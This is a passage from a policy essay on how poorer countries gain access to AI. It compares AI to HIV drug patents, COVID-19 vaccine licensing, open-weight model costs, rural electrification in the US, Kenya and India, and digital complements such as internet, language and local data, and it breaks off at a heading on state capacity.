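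Such a country would have little warning and no obvious way to appeal. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June executive order relies on broad presidential discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Even a long supply contract like those for pneumococcal vaccine might not protect the country, since India's halt on vaccine exports showed that a government can override one.

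This problem has already occurred with ordinary software in a poorer country. In July 2025 Microsoft, an American company, cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. The Indian government had imposed no restriction of its own. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

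A supplier state that uses such power often will lose customers. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the American risk-analysis company Stratfor, warns that limits on releases and exports could shift foreign sales to Chinese competitors. That gives Washington a reason for restraint and gives poorer countries some bargaining power while there are at least two serious suppliers. They may have more if they negotiate together, a lesson that Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws for middle-sized powers from earlier cyber crises.

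Bangladesh restarted mass vaccination in the summer of 2021, largely with doses from the Chinese company Sinopharm and donations through COVAX. A ministry can switch to another AI model much faster, provided it has kept its own records and test questions, written its software to work with other companies' models, and tested the replacement in advance. An open-weight model on a local server could be the last resort.

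## Patents, know-how and open-weight models

In 2021 Bangladesh had to wait for an Indian factory to supply AstraZeneca's vaccine because no Bangladeshi company was making it. A country may be unable to make a product because the law forbids it, or because nobody there knows how. Campaigners and drug companies have argued for decades about which obstacle does more harm. The answer matters for AI because the makers of frontier models protect them mainly by secrecy.

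An inventor has to publish a description of the invention in return for the sole rights that a patent gives. A trade secret is information that a company protects by not publishing it. The law punishes theft of the secret, but anyone may work it out independently. Know-how is the unpublished practical knowledge needed to make a product, such as how fast to stir a tank of living cells. Some of it is in manuals that a company guards as trade secrets. The rest is in the heads of its staff, who can usually pass it on only by working alongside the people who need it.

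A patent holder can let another company make the product by granting a voluntary licence, a contract that usually lists the countries where the copies may be sold. A compulsory licence is a government's permission to make or import a patented product without the patent holder's consent, though the patent holder still gets paid.

### What TRIPS requires

Governments used to decide for themselves what inventors could patent. Many excluded medicines, and Greece, Portugal and Spain still did so in the early 1990s, according to *The Intellectual Property and Public Health Regime Complex* (Fernández and Heinzel, 2025). India granted patents on ways of making a drug but not on the drug itself, so an Indian company that found another way to make it could sell a copy.

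The 1995 agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) ended most of that freedom. It requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to grant patents of at least 20 years in every field of technology, including medicines. Many poorer countries objected, but they had to accept or reject the agreement as part of a package that also promised them better access to rich countries' markets. Developing countries had until 2005 at the latest to comply on medicines, as the WTO working paper *Product patents and access to innovative medicines in a post-TRIPS era* (2019) explains. The least developed countries, which the UN lists as the poorest and most vulnerable, don't have to grant or enforce patents on medicines until 2033 (UNAIDS, *Extended TRIPS transition period for pharmaceutical products*, 2015).

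TRIPS allows compulsory licences, but it originally required the copies to be mainly for the market of the country that issued the licence. This left out the countries that most needed help. Malawi could issue a licence, but it had no factory to use it, and a foreign factory could not copy a patented drug mainly for export to Malawi.

In the Doha declaration of 2001, WTO members affirmed that every country could issue compulsory licences and decide the grounds for them. Two years later they set up a procedure for exporting medicines made under these licences, which became a permanent amendment in 2017. Only Rwanda has ever imported medicine under it (Medical Xpress, 2022), and its HIV pills from a Canadian company took more than a year to arrive. Fernández and Heinzel report that the procedure may still have helped poorer countries bargain with drug companies. The United States and the European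 Union have used trade deals to press for stricter patent rules than TRIPS requires.

### HIV drugs: from $10,000 to under $100

In 2000 a year of standard HIV treatment cost $10,439 from the companies that held the patents. The drugs are small molecules, and a competent chemist can work out how to make them from published information and a sample. Indian companies had the factories, and until 2005 no Indian patents stopped them from making the drugs. They could also combine drugs from several patent holders in one pill. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) a year's treatment for $350.

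Legal obstacles in the importing countries then began to fall. Two months after Cipla's offer, about forty drug companies dropped a lawsuit against South Africa over a law that allowed cheaper imports. Thailand and Brazil later issued compulsory licences for HIV drugs. By June 2006 the cheapest generic treatment, a copy made by a company other than the inventor, cost $132, and the original makers had cut their lowest price to $549 (MSF's *Untangling the Web of Antiretroviral Price Reductions* (2016)). By 2013 the generic price had fallen below $100. In 2016, when 17 million people were on treatment, Americans were still paying nearly $30,000 a year for a combination that Indian companies sold for $100.

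MSF credits the fall in antiretroviral prices mainly to competition among generic makers, and UNAIDS's *Big drops in the cost of antiretroviral medicines* (2021) also credits pressure from activists. Donors' money also helped by giving manufacturers large, regular orders. Where orders were small, the right to make copies did little to lower the price. In 2016 the original maker of darunavir, a drug for patients whose first treatment had failed, charged $663 a year, while generic versions cost $1,217.

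Indian companies have had to respect patents on new medicines since 2005, so cheap copies of newer HIV drugs depend largely on voluntary licences. The Medicines Patent Pool, which began work in 2010, negotiates many of them. Patent holders license drugs to the pool, which licenses them to several generic manufacturers that compete on price. ViiV, the maker of dolutegravir, agreed to this in 2014. In 2016 a generic version of dolutegravir alone was due to cost $44 a year. By 2023 the Global Fund, which buys medicines for poorer countries, could get a pill combining dolutegravir with two other drugs for less than $45 a year (Global Fund (2023)). In 2025 it bought this pill from a Kenyan company for Mozambique, its first purchase of a standard HIV treatment made in Africa (Global Fund (2025)).

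A voluntary licence helps only the countries it covers. AbbVie sold another second-line drug to the least developed countries for $231 a year but charged a group of mostly middle-income countries $740, and in 2014 Malaysia was quoted more than $3,500.

The newest example is lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV for six months. Its list price in the United States is over $28,000 a year. Its inventor, Gilead, licensed six generic manufacturers without charging royalties, and generic versions will cost $40 a year in 120 countries from 2027 (CHAI's *2025 HIV Market Report* (2025)). That price is in line with one estimate of production costs, $35–46 per patient a year for 2 million patients and $25 for 5 million (HIVMA's *HIV Preventive Treatment Could Be Sold for One Thousandth of Current List* (2025)). Gilead's chief executive said the company had signed the licences and handed over the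 technology within two weeks of getting the trial results, according to Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir*. Even so, the first generic injections will reach patients about three years after those results. The 120 countries do not include Brazil, Argentina, Mexico or Peru, although volunteers in all four took part in the trials.

### The COVID-19 waiver

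In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed that the WTO suspend 18 provisions of TRIPS to remove legal barriers to COVID-19 vaccines quickly. The suspension would cover copyright, industrial designs, patents and trade secrets, and last until most of the world was immune (*Compulsory licensing of pharmaceuticals during public health crisis*). They later narrowed the proposal to health products and a period of at least three years. It gained 65 co-sponsors and the support of more than 100 WTO members (South Centre's *TRIPS Waiver* (2022)). The European Union led the opposition. The United States also opposed the proposal at first, but supported a waiver for vaccines in May 2021.

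The June 2022 compromise covered only vaccine patents. Under the WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022), a developing country may authorise a company to make a patented COVID-19 vaccine without first asking the owner for a licence, and export any share of the output to other developing countries. The right lasts until June 2027. Legal scholars at Germany's Max Planck Society concluded that the decision's only substantive change to international law was to the limit on exports (Hilty and Kim (2022), in *Position Statement of 5 July 2022*). Campaigners at Knowledge Ecology International called it "a narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction, not a waiver".

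Governments must notify the WTO when they use the decision, and none is known to have done so. Talks on extending it to tests and treatments ended without agreement in 2024. By June 2022, Covid-19 vaccines were no longer scarce. The South African company Aspen was licensed to make and sell its own brand of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, but its production lines stood idle because neither African governments nor COVAX placed orders (*Implementation of the WHO Pandemic Agreement*).

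### Moderna's pledge and AstraZeneca's licence

In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not promise to teach anyone how to make its vaccine. The vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that gives human cells instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus. The molecule's sequence was public, but no other company brought a copy to market during the emergency.

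The WHO, the Medicines Patent Pool and their partners tried to fill that gap in 2021 with a technology hub in South Africa. They asked Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech for licences, but both refused, so scientists at Afrigen, a small Cape Town company, worked from published information on Moderna's vaccine. They had made a laboratory-scale version by early 2022. The hub never supplied COVID-19 vaccine in quantity, and Fernández and Heinzel report that it still faces serious obstacles.

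AstraZeneca, by contrast, licensed its vaccine in June 2020 to the Serum Institute of India, already the world's largest vaccine manufacturer by number of doses, and helped the company set up production. Indians began to get the vaccine in January 2021, and the Serum Institute had made a billion doses before the end of that year.

| | HIV pills | AstraZeneca's vaccine | mRNA vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
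| Could outsiders work out how to make it? | Yes | Only with difficulty | Slowly |
| Did the patent holder give permission? | Not at first, but India did not require it | Yes | Moderna promised not to sue, Pfizer-BioNTech refused a licence |
| Did the inventor teach others? | They did not need it | Yes | Not the hub |
| Were suitable factories ready in poorer countries? | Yes, in India | Yes, in India | Very few |
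| What happened? | The price fell by 99% | A billion doses from India in 2021 | No large supply from the hub |

### Were patents the barrier?

People who blame patents point out that a company cannot easily borrow money for a factory that a lawsuit might close. An mRNA vaccine also draws on inventions from several companies, so Moderna's pledge removed only some of the legal risk. A compulsory licence covers one product in one country, and Rwanda's experience showed how slow the process can be. Critics add that taxpayers had paid for much of the research on COVID-19 vaccines.

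Drug companies and the governments that sided with them blamed a lack of factories, shortages of ingredients and restrictions on trade. The drug industry's international federation complained that the WTO decision did nothing about trade, which it considered the biggest barrier (Balfour (2022), in *WTO waives intellectual property rights for COVID-19 vaccines*). India's halt on exports supports that point. The law professors Bryan Mercurio and Pratyush Nath Upreti, whom Fernández and Heinzel quote, argue that patents encouraged the research spending that produced several vaccines within a year.

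For COVID-19 vaccines, the evidence suggests that the main barriers were a lack of know-how and factories. A vaccine is much harder to copy than a pill, because small changes in the process can alter the product, and a regulator may then want new trials. The original waiver proposal covered trade secrets, but it would only have freed governments from their duty to protect them. It could not have made a company in Massachusetts reveal its methods to one in Cape Town. *Compulsory licensing of trade secrets* argues that companies will not share these secrets voluntarily, because they risk losing them for good, and proposes that governments compel them to. Only a government with power over the company could do that, and in most cases that would be a rich country's government.

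Patents were clearly the main barrier for HIV drugs. Removing them brought prices down because Indian companies already knew the chemistry and had the factories. Removing patents on mRNA vaccines in 2020 would probably have done little before 2022, but it would have done more for a country that had already learned to make the vaccines.

Donors have since turned to supporting vaccine factories in Africa. Africa has a fifth of the world's people and makes less than 0.1% of its vaccines. At the end of 2023, Gavi's staff asked its board for up to $1 billion over ten years to change that (Gavi (2023)). Under the proposal, an African company that makes a priority vaccine from scratch would get $20 million when the WHO approves it and 50 cents for each dose it then sells through UNICEF's tenders. A company would have to win those tenders to get the payments per dose, so it would still need to find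 buyers, which Aspen had not managed to do.

### Weights, recipe and compute

Frontier AI looks more like an mRNA vaccine than an HIV pill, because patents play little part in keeping others from copying it. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic keeps its model's weights on its own or rented servers and does not publish the data and methods behind them. A compulsory licence would therefore give a poorer country almost nothing it could use. Outsiders can imitate a closed model by training another model on its answers (distillation), but the companies' terms forbid this and the copy is usually worse than the original.

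A developer that publishes a model's weights gives away more than Moderna did. Moderna's patents were of little use to a factory without the company's know-how, whereas anyone who downloads the weights has the finished product and can copy it perfectly at almost no cost. But the weights don't give them the ability to make the next model, which takes data, expertise and a great deal of compute.

| | Closed model through an app or API | Open-weight model | Fully open-source model |
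|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user download the finished model? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the developer publish the training data and code? | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Who provides the compute to run it? | The company | The user, or a hosting firm | The user, or a hosting firm |
| Can the company take it back? | Yes | No | No |

A licence like Gilead's, which limits generic lenacapavir to 120 countries, would be hard to copy for AI. Customs officers can look for lenacapavir shipped out of those countries, but weights leaked from one ministry could be on servers worldwide within hours. A company that wanted to help only poorer countries would do better to let a trusted data centre in the region run its closed model for them.

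### How good the open models are, and what they cost to run

The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Google, the French company Mistral and others also publish weights, and OpenAI has for a couple of its models. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a country whose hospitals use the best open model can have an adoption lag, measured by the age of the best version in use, of well under a year. Whether a few months matter depends on the job. The World Bank sees the greatest danger in fraud detection and cyberdefence, where criminals may have newer models than the defenders. A nurse line that passed its tests last year will still work as well after a better model comes out.

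The World Bank reports that processing a million tokens with a model as good as the first version of ChatGPT cost about $20 in late 2022 and 7 cents two years later, a fall of more than 99%. The price of HIV treatment took about 13 years to fall as far. Open models helped lower AI prices, because providers of closed models have to keep their prices low or offer something better.

Running a large open model at home is much more expensive. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each they fill 671 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, and the model needs extra memory for each conversation, so the usual choice would be a server with eight such chips. Suppose the server costs $300,000, lasts five years and draws 10 kilowatts, with electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. It would then cost about $60,000 a year for the machine and $13,000 for power. The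 nurse line with 12 million questions a year could run in any of these ways:

| Model, at 2025 prices | Yearly cost | Where the questions go |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's smallest, through its API | $2,300 | An American company |
| DeepSeek-V3, through DeepSeek's API | $6,200 | A Chinese company |
| DeepSeek-V3, on the ministry's own server | $73,000, plus cooling and staff | Nowhere, they stay in the ministry |
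| Anthropic's most expensive, through its API | $360,000 | An American company |

For this one service, the ministry would pay nearly twelve times as much to run DeepSeek-V3 on its own server as to buy the same answers from DeepSeek. In return, it would get privacy and a service that no foreign company or government can switch off. The line receives only about 23 questions a minute, far fewer than the server can handle, so several ministries could share the machine and its cost. The ministry could also pay a hosting firm in a trusted country to run the same weights. A small model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop, but it is much less capable.

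### SEA-LION, Latam-GPT and other adaptations

A team can adapt an open-weight model by briefly training it further on new text, such as Thai-language newspapers or a ministry's own treatment guidelines. This costs a tiny fraction as much as training a frontier model, because the original developer has already paid for most of the training. Many models perform poorly in local languages, and this is one way to improve them.

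AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, makes a family of models called SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. It trained the first ones from scratch, then built later versions on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence led the work on Latam-GPT, which also starts from Llama and is trained further on material from across Latin America. Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained its own tiny model, InkubaLM, for five African languages, with about 0.4 billion weights.

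Singapore and Chile are high-income countries, although many of the people their models are meant for live in poorer ones. The skills also exist in poorer countries. India has more AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, than any high-income country except the United States (World Bank). That is partly because India has a large population, and the count doesn't measure how many of the projects anyone uses.

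SEA-LION's history also shows how a country can avoid depending on a single supplier. When a better base model appeared, AI Singapore could switch to it and keep its own collection of texts and tests, though it still needed someone else to publish a good base model.

### Will companies keep publishing weights?

The World Bank warns that open models may not keep coming. In data from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the open share of newly released "notable" models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. The Bank calls this a steady decline, but its chart shows the share at 45% in 2022, 50% in 2023, 39% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. The number of open models could still be growing while their share falls, and a health ministry needs only one good one. The open share includes models whose licences forbid commercial use, so a company in Nairobi could not use them to sell a service.

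The behaviour of individual companies is more worrying. Meta, whose Llama models were the base for many local adaptations, has paused work on its most powerful open model and released a newer model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. The World Bank explains that companies tend to give a technology away when they expect to earn more in a related market than they lose. A popular free model, for example, can bring customers to Alibaba's cloud computing business. Such a company may stop giving models away once its model is good enough to sell on its own, or once its government objects.

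If companies stopped releasing open weights, poorer countries would keep the models they have, because nobody can withdraw weights already public, but those models would slowly fall behind. Public money could partly protect against this. The Swiss AI Initiative has released Apertus, a fully open-source model whose training data and code others can reuse. Apertus is well short of the frontier, and a public project that tried to stay at the frontier would face the rising training costs that push companies to keep their weights private.

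## Infrastructure and complements: what electrification shows about access without benefit

A health ministry can download an open-weight model for free, but many of its clinics may be unable to use it because they lack power, a signal or a suitable phone. Electrification has had this problem for much longer. Governments usually report how many homes are connected. They less often report how much power each home regularly uses, or whether people became richer, healthier or better educated as a result. In rich countries, connection, use and benefit have gone together for so long that it is easy to assume the first brings the other two.

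### Loans for American farmers

Most American farms still had no electricity in the 1930s, long after towns had it. Power companies estimated that a rural line could cost $2,000 a mile and doubted that farmers would use enough electricity to pay for it. The industry had tested farm electrification in the 1920s near Red Wing, Minnesota, by equipping ten farms with nearly every electric machine then on sale. According to *Rural Lines—USA*, an official history by the Rural Electrification Administration, the farmers' operating costs fell as their electricity bills rose. But few farmers could afford that much equipment.

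Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in 1935, with $100 million to lend. The power companies offered to take the money, and argued that farmers' real problem was paying for wiring and appliances. The REA turned them down and lent mostly to customer-owned cooperatives. But Congress took up the companies' point in 1936 and allowed loans for wiring and appliances too (Sablik 2020, *Electrifying Rural America*).

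Joining a cooperative cost $5, and the REA would probably approve a line if the organisers signed up three members for every mile. Its engineers brought the cost of a line below $825 a mile by using simpler wiring, spacing the poles further apart and buying materials in bulk. At three farms a mile, that is below $275 a farm instead of $667. A 25-year loan of $275 at 3% costs about $16 a year to repay.

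About 11% of US farms had electricity in 1935, roughly half had it by the end of the Second World War, and almost 97% did by 1960 (Living New Deal's *Rural Electrification Administration (REA) (1935)*). Fewer than 1% of the REA's loans defaulted. Farmers used the power to milk cows, chill the milk and warm their hens, and on many farms the machines more than paid for themselves. Sablik cites an estimate that electricity was worth $2,400 to a typical farm, or 24% of a year's income.

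He also cites a review by the economists Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram, who considered credit for wiring and appliances crucial to the American success. American farmers also had far more to spend on machines than most farmers in poorer countries have today. The REA's first head, Morris Cooke, pointed out that in the Mississippi Valley seven farms had a car for every one that had electricity.

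### What Kenyan households would pay

Kenya's rural electrification agency began by connecting schools, clinics and markets, which brought power lines close to millions of homes, but few of those homes connected. In the 150 communities that Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019) studied in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, 94.5% of households within 600 metres of a transformer had no electricity. A connection cost $398, and most rural Kenyans lived on less than $1,000 a year.

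The three economists randomly chose 75 of the communities for discounts. Households there had eight weeks to accept, and also got a free board with a light socket and two power outlets. The other 75 communities faced the normal price.

| Price of a connection | Share of households that took it |
|---|---|
| Free | Nearly all |
| $171 | 23.7% |
| $284 | 7.1% |
| $398 (normal price) | 1.3% |

The energy ministry had expected many more takers at $171, the price it later chose for its own mass programme.

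These choices also give an estimate of what electricity was worth to people. A household that pays $171 must value the connection at $171 or more, so the share that accepts at each price shows how the value varies across the community. The total value came to $12,421 for an average community of 85 unconnected homes, or $147 each. Connecting all of them would cost $62,618, or $739 each. The connections the project built cost more, $1,226 on average, because they were more scattered.

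Lee and colleagues checked the figure separately, using the amount of electricity that newly connected homes consumed. These homes used only about 11 kilowatt-hours a month, and the researchers valued a lifetime of use at that level at $98–293. Homes that already had power before the study used about 70 kilowatt-hours a month. The Nairobi average was 190, and at that level a connection would be worth $1,857–5,572.

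The team found no detectable improvement in families' assets, spending, health or children's test scores 16 or 32 months after connection. People worked somewhat longer hours and reported being more satisfied with life. A lack of money for appliances can explain much of the lack of gains. The connection fee cannot, because the main comparison was between families offered a free connection and families offered no discount.

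The service was also poor. Households waited 188 days on average for power after completing the paperwork. Almost a fifth of the transformers failed for long periods, typically about four months. Contractors put up 21% fewer poles than the budget allowed. Many families could not raise the cash in eight weeks. When asked, 58% said they would pay $171 if they had time, but only 27% said they would if they had to find the money in six weeks. Lee and colleagues calculate that if Kenya fixed all of these problems and incomes kept growing for 30 years, mass connection would yield $83 more per household than it cost. The study therefore measures the effect of a connection from a weak utility on very poor people in under three years. American farmers had better service, cheap credit and decades to find uses for their electricity.

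### Why larger Indian villages gained more

India tried mass electrification on a much larger scale. A national programme that began in 2005 covered more than 400,000 villages, extended lines to shops and irrigation pumps as well as homes, and gave free connections to households below the poverty line. By 2011 it had spent about $5.5 billion and connected 17.5 million households.

In the electrification programme's early years, a village qualified only if one of its neighbourhoods had at least 300 people. A village of 310 people differs little from one of 290 except that it qualified, so Burlig and Preonas (2024), in *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?*, compared more than 10,000 villages close to the cutoff. For larger villages, they compared districts that got funding early with districts that got it later or never.

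Electricity use rose modestly. In early districts, the programme connected about one in seven of the rural households that had no power before. More homes had electric lights and fans, but families did not buy costlier appliances (Burlig and Preonas). In villages of about 300 people, eligibility raised spending per person by at most 2%, and the best estimate was zero or slightly below.

A programme that connects only some homes will have small average effects. Burlig and Preonas therefore scaled up their results to estimate the effect of connecting every home. If a programme raises the share of connected homes by 20 percentage points and spending by 1%, for example, full coverage should raise spending by about 5%. They then compared 20 years of gains with the costs. The estimated yearly return on full electrification was 0% in a village of 300 people, 13% at 1,000 people and 33% at 2,000.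 Governments commonly want at least 10–12%.

Larger villages cost less per person to supply, and they were the only ones where the number of firms grew. An electric mill or a cold store needs customers, and a village of 300 people has few. The 33% return is much less certain than the poor result for small villages. The best estimate is that full electrification would nearly double spending per person in larger villages, but the margin of error runs from a 40% fall to more than a tripling. A separate calculation from households' electricity use also gives a better result for larger villages. In Maryland Today's *Getting on Electric Grid Might Not End Poverty*, Preonas suggests that clinics, schools or roads may be what works, or electricity together with several of them.

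### How a power company goes broke selling power

Many connected homes in poorer countries get power for only part of the day. *The Consequences of Treating Electricity as a Right* (Burgess, Greenstone and colleagues, 2020) traces this to unpaid bills, using evidence from Bihar, a large and poor Indian state.

In 2018–19 Bihar's utility paid generators 6.8 cents for each kilowatt-hour and charged households about 4 cents. About 10% of the power was lost in the wires, and illegal connections took another 20%. Customers left about 15% of their bills unpaid. The utility therefore collected 2.3 cents for each kilowatt-hour it bought. Government subsidies raised that to 5.8 cents at best, a cent less than the utility paid for the electricity, before any spending on poles, repairs or staff.

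The utility loses money on every unit it sells, so it limits its losses by switching off whole areas for hours at a time. Burgess and colleagues studied 172 local lines, mostly rural, each serving about 2,500 homes and businesses. Customers got about 17 hours of power a day on average. Areas that paid in full got slightly less than areas that paid nothing, because the utility did not match supply to payment. Customers who see no better service for paying have less reason to pay, so the losses continue.

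Burgess and colleagues blame unpaid bills on a widespread belief that electricity is a right, which makes politicians unwilling to cut anyone off. They do not object to subsidies as such. A poor family may be unable to pay, but the effect on the utility is the same. Large towns in Bihar do much better, with over 90% of bills paid.

An AI company is less exposed to this trap because it can close one customer's account without cutting off the neighbours. A free public service could still face a similar problem if use outgrew the ministry's budget and the ministry had to ration questions.

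### Mission 300, and solar panels without a mission

The largest current effort to connect people is Mission 300, which the World Bank and the African Development Bank launched in 2024. It aims to give 300 million Africans electricity for the first time by 2030. By June 2026 it had connected over 50 million people in 40 countries, according to the World Bank's *Under Mission 300, A New Way of Doing Business* (2026). Tanzania accounts for 7.5 million of them, and Ethiopia, which made connections cheaper, accounts for 4.6 million. In Nigeria, projects led by private companies connected more than 4.5 million.

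The count starts in July 2023 and includes projects that the banks had approved before the launch. They defend this by saying that large energy projects take years to deliver (Xinhua's *Over 50 mln Africans connected to electricity under continental power access program* (2026)). The program has connected about 17 million people a year on average, and reaching the target would take about 55 million a year from now through 2030. The pace has nearly doubled since the start, so it is probably a little over 20 million a year now, well under half of what the target requires. An earlier World Bank blog post, *Mission 300*, reported 32 million people connected and projects under way for another 157 million. Together these would leave the banks more than 100 million short.

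The headline number covers connections to the grid or to smaller local systems, and does not measure how much power people use. The Kenyan and Indian results suggest that the benefits will depend heavily on reliability, appliances and local business. The programme tries to address some of this through national plans, or "compacts", which 36 governments have adopted. These are meant to remove obstacles that slow projects and to attract private investors.

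Solar power has spread quickly in some places with no comparable campaign. The price of panels fell by roughly 90% in about 15 years, mainly because Chinese factories expanded so fast. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, according to the energy research group Ember, after its grid prices rose steeply. Households, farms and factories bought them largely with their own money. Ember also found that Africa's imports rose by 60% in the year to June 2025, to about 15 gigawatts. Both figures are for panels shipped, and some may still be in warehouses.

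Low prices did less for very poor families. In the Kenyan study area, about 3% of unconnected households had a home solar system in 2014, and only 14% of the comparison group had one by the follow-up surveys, even though sellers commonly offered credit. Most small systems can run lights and charge phones but can't power a welder or a refrigerator. *Demand for Electricity on the Global Electrification Frontier* (Burgess 2020) cites a Kenyan survey in which grid customers owned more power-hungry appliances than solar users did. Solar can also worsen a utility's finances, because the customers who leave the grid first tend to be the ones who paid their bills.

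### What AI needs around it

A complement is anything else a technology needs to be useful. Electricity needed wiring, appliances, credit and customers. AI needs power, a network, a device, a language the model handles well, local data and people who can act on the model's answers.

Charging a phone every day takes less than one kilowatt-hour a month, under a tenth of what newly connected Kenyan homes used. The heavy computing happens in a distant data centre, so a small solar panel is enough for a nurse to use a chatbot. Using software to read X-rays takes much more power, because the X-ray machine needs a strong and steady supply. A 2023 report by the WHO, the World Bank and two energy agencies found that about 15% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa had no electricity and that only about half of the hospitals had a reliable supply. The World Bank figures showed that unreliable internet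 is even more common than unreliable power in the region's rural schools.

**Internet and devices.** The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that 23% of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 94% in high-income countries. The newsletter Under Development reports that 13% of people in sub-Saharan Africa live beyond the reach of mobile broadband, and another 60% live within reach but do not use it. Building more towers would therefore help far fewer people than making the internet affordable and worth using. For the poorest fifth of the region's people, the cheapest internet-capable device costs about 99% of a month's income. Many more people in poorer countries have a mobile phone than have a smartphone, and even basic phones are far from universal in low-income countries (World Bank).

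**Language.** A few languages dominate the text that companies use to train models. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, its o3 model correctly answered about 91% of a set of exam questions in Spanish, 86% in Swahili and 78% in Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers in Nigeria and Benin. The questions were the same in each language, so the difference comes from the model's grasp of the language. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap for languages like these, but thousands of smaller languages have no such test. The exam questions also don't test speech, which matters most to people who cannot read.

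Under Development lists several medical systems that failed outside the places where they were trained. One tuberculosis program flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays in a South African study. A skin-disease app, tested largely on light skin and rated about 70% accurate by its makers, included the right diagnosis among its top five guesses in only 17% of cases in Uganda. That app predates today's general-purpose models, but models from 2025 scored under 20% on West African images of neglected diseases such as yaws and leprosy. Developers can fix some of these failures by testing and adjusting a system with local data. The WHO has recommended software for reading tuberculosis X-rays since 2021, so a failure in one place does not mean the whole approach is unsound. But collecting the data is slow where records are on paper. In a 2024 survey of Bangladeshi doctors, only 5% kept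 patient records digitally. According to the World Bank, the obstacle that governments using AI name most often is the quality and availability of data.

A correct answer may be of little use to someone who cannot act on it. Five-year survival from breast cancer is about 90% in the United States and 40% in South Africa, and earlier detection by AI would not close much of that gap where chemotherapy and radiotherapy are scarce. Under Development also cites a review of farm advice programmes, which often taught farmers something new but did not consistently raise yields or profits, partly because farmers lacked credit or buyers.

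Gaps in complements compound when a service needs several of them. Suppose a service needs a power supply, a signal, a device, a language the model knows and a trained worker, and that each is present in 80% of clinics. If the gaps fall at random, only 33% of clinics have all five, and supplying one of the five everywhere raises that to 41%. If instead the same 20% of clinics lack everything, the other 80% can use the service at once, but money spent on any single item for the remaining 20% achieves nothing. Real gaps lie between these two cases, since remote clinics tend to lack several things together.

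### Can AI leapfrog, as phones did?

Leapfrogging means skipping a stage that richer countries went through. *Under Development* doubts that AI will follow this path, but describes the best-known example, mobile phones in sub-Saharan Africa. In much of the region, fewer than one adult in fifty ever had a landline, but mobile phones reached about half of the region's adults within two decades. Kenya's M-Pesa then let people send and store money by phone, without a bank branch. By one estimate it lifted 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2% of the country's total, and women gained most.

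Optimists expect AI to repeat this, because it can use phones that people already have. ChatGPT's rapid arrival supports them, as does India's monsoon service, which reached millions of farmers by text message. The World Bank finds that earlier investment in digital tools helped firms in poorer countries adopt AI quickly. AI also supplies skills that poorer countries lack. The shortage of radiologists is worst in low- and lower-middle-income countries, so a program that reads scans could do more good there than in a rich country's hospital.

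The sceptics reply that mobile money asked much less of its users:

| | Mobile money | AI by text message or call | Chatbot app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Basic phone | Basic phone | Smartphone or computer |
| Network | Ordinary phone signal | Ordinary phone signal | Internet |
| Language | A short menu, translated once | The model must understand free questions | The model must understand free questions |
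| Local data | Only the user's account | Prices, treatment guidelines, weather and so on | The same, for local advice |
| To benefit, the user also needs | An agent nearby with cash | Medicine, credit or a buyer, depending on the question | The same |

Text and voice services remove the need for a smartphone, which answers part of the objection, but they do not address language, data or the missing medicine. The World Bank finds that skills, connectivity and support for local languages are the central barriers to using AI in services that deal directly with the public, especially in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

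Another objection is that poorer countries have less office work for AI to speed up. Under Development reports that about 57% of workers in low-income countries are in farming, compared with 3% in high-income countries. The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing economies than in rich ones if the kinds of work people do and their rates of AI use stay the same. Both are likely to change before long, so the forecast is a better guide to the next few years than to the next few decades.

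The two sides disagree most about whether AI will attract its own complements. Phones did, because customers paid for the towers that companies built, the charging that shopkeepers sold, and the agents that M-Pesa recruited in villages no bank had served. Under Development points out that electricity has been extremely useful for 140 years and still has not reached much of Africa. An investor who fixes one bottleneck also earns little while others remain.

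The evidence so far supports the optimists' view that AI arrives quickly and the sceptics' view that the poorest gain little from it. The monsoon forecasts did well because farmers need nothing new to sow a week later. But when an AI service advises a nurse to refer a patient to a surgeon, the patient still needs a road, an ambulance and an operating theatre. Private companies may well extend networks and sell cheaper smartphones, since users pay for both. They have much less reason to digitise a rural clinic's records or collect speech recordings in a language with few paying customers, so this work could take a long time unless governments or donors pay for it.

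## State capacity: the same supply with different results

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It differs from wealth, because a government with money can still fail to pay its nurses on time, and from political will, because a president may sincerely want every child vaccinated and have no means of finding the children. In *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014), Alberto Chong and three other economists isolated state capacity by sending ten letters to invented business addresses in each of 159 countries and counting how many came back. Every country belonged to a convention that requires post offices to return such letters. All ten came back from 21 countries, including Algeria and Uruguay, and none came back from 16, including Russia. Returning a letter costs almost nothing and faces no political opposition, so money and will explain little of the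 difference.

### The same vaccines in Rwanda and Nigeria

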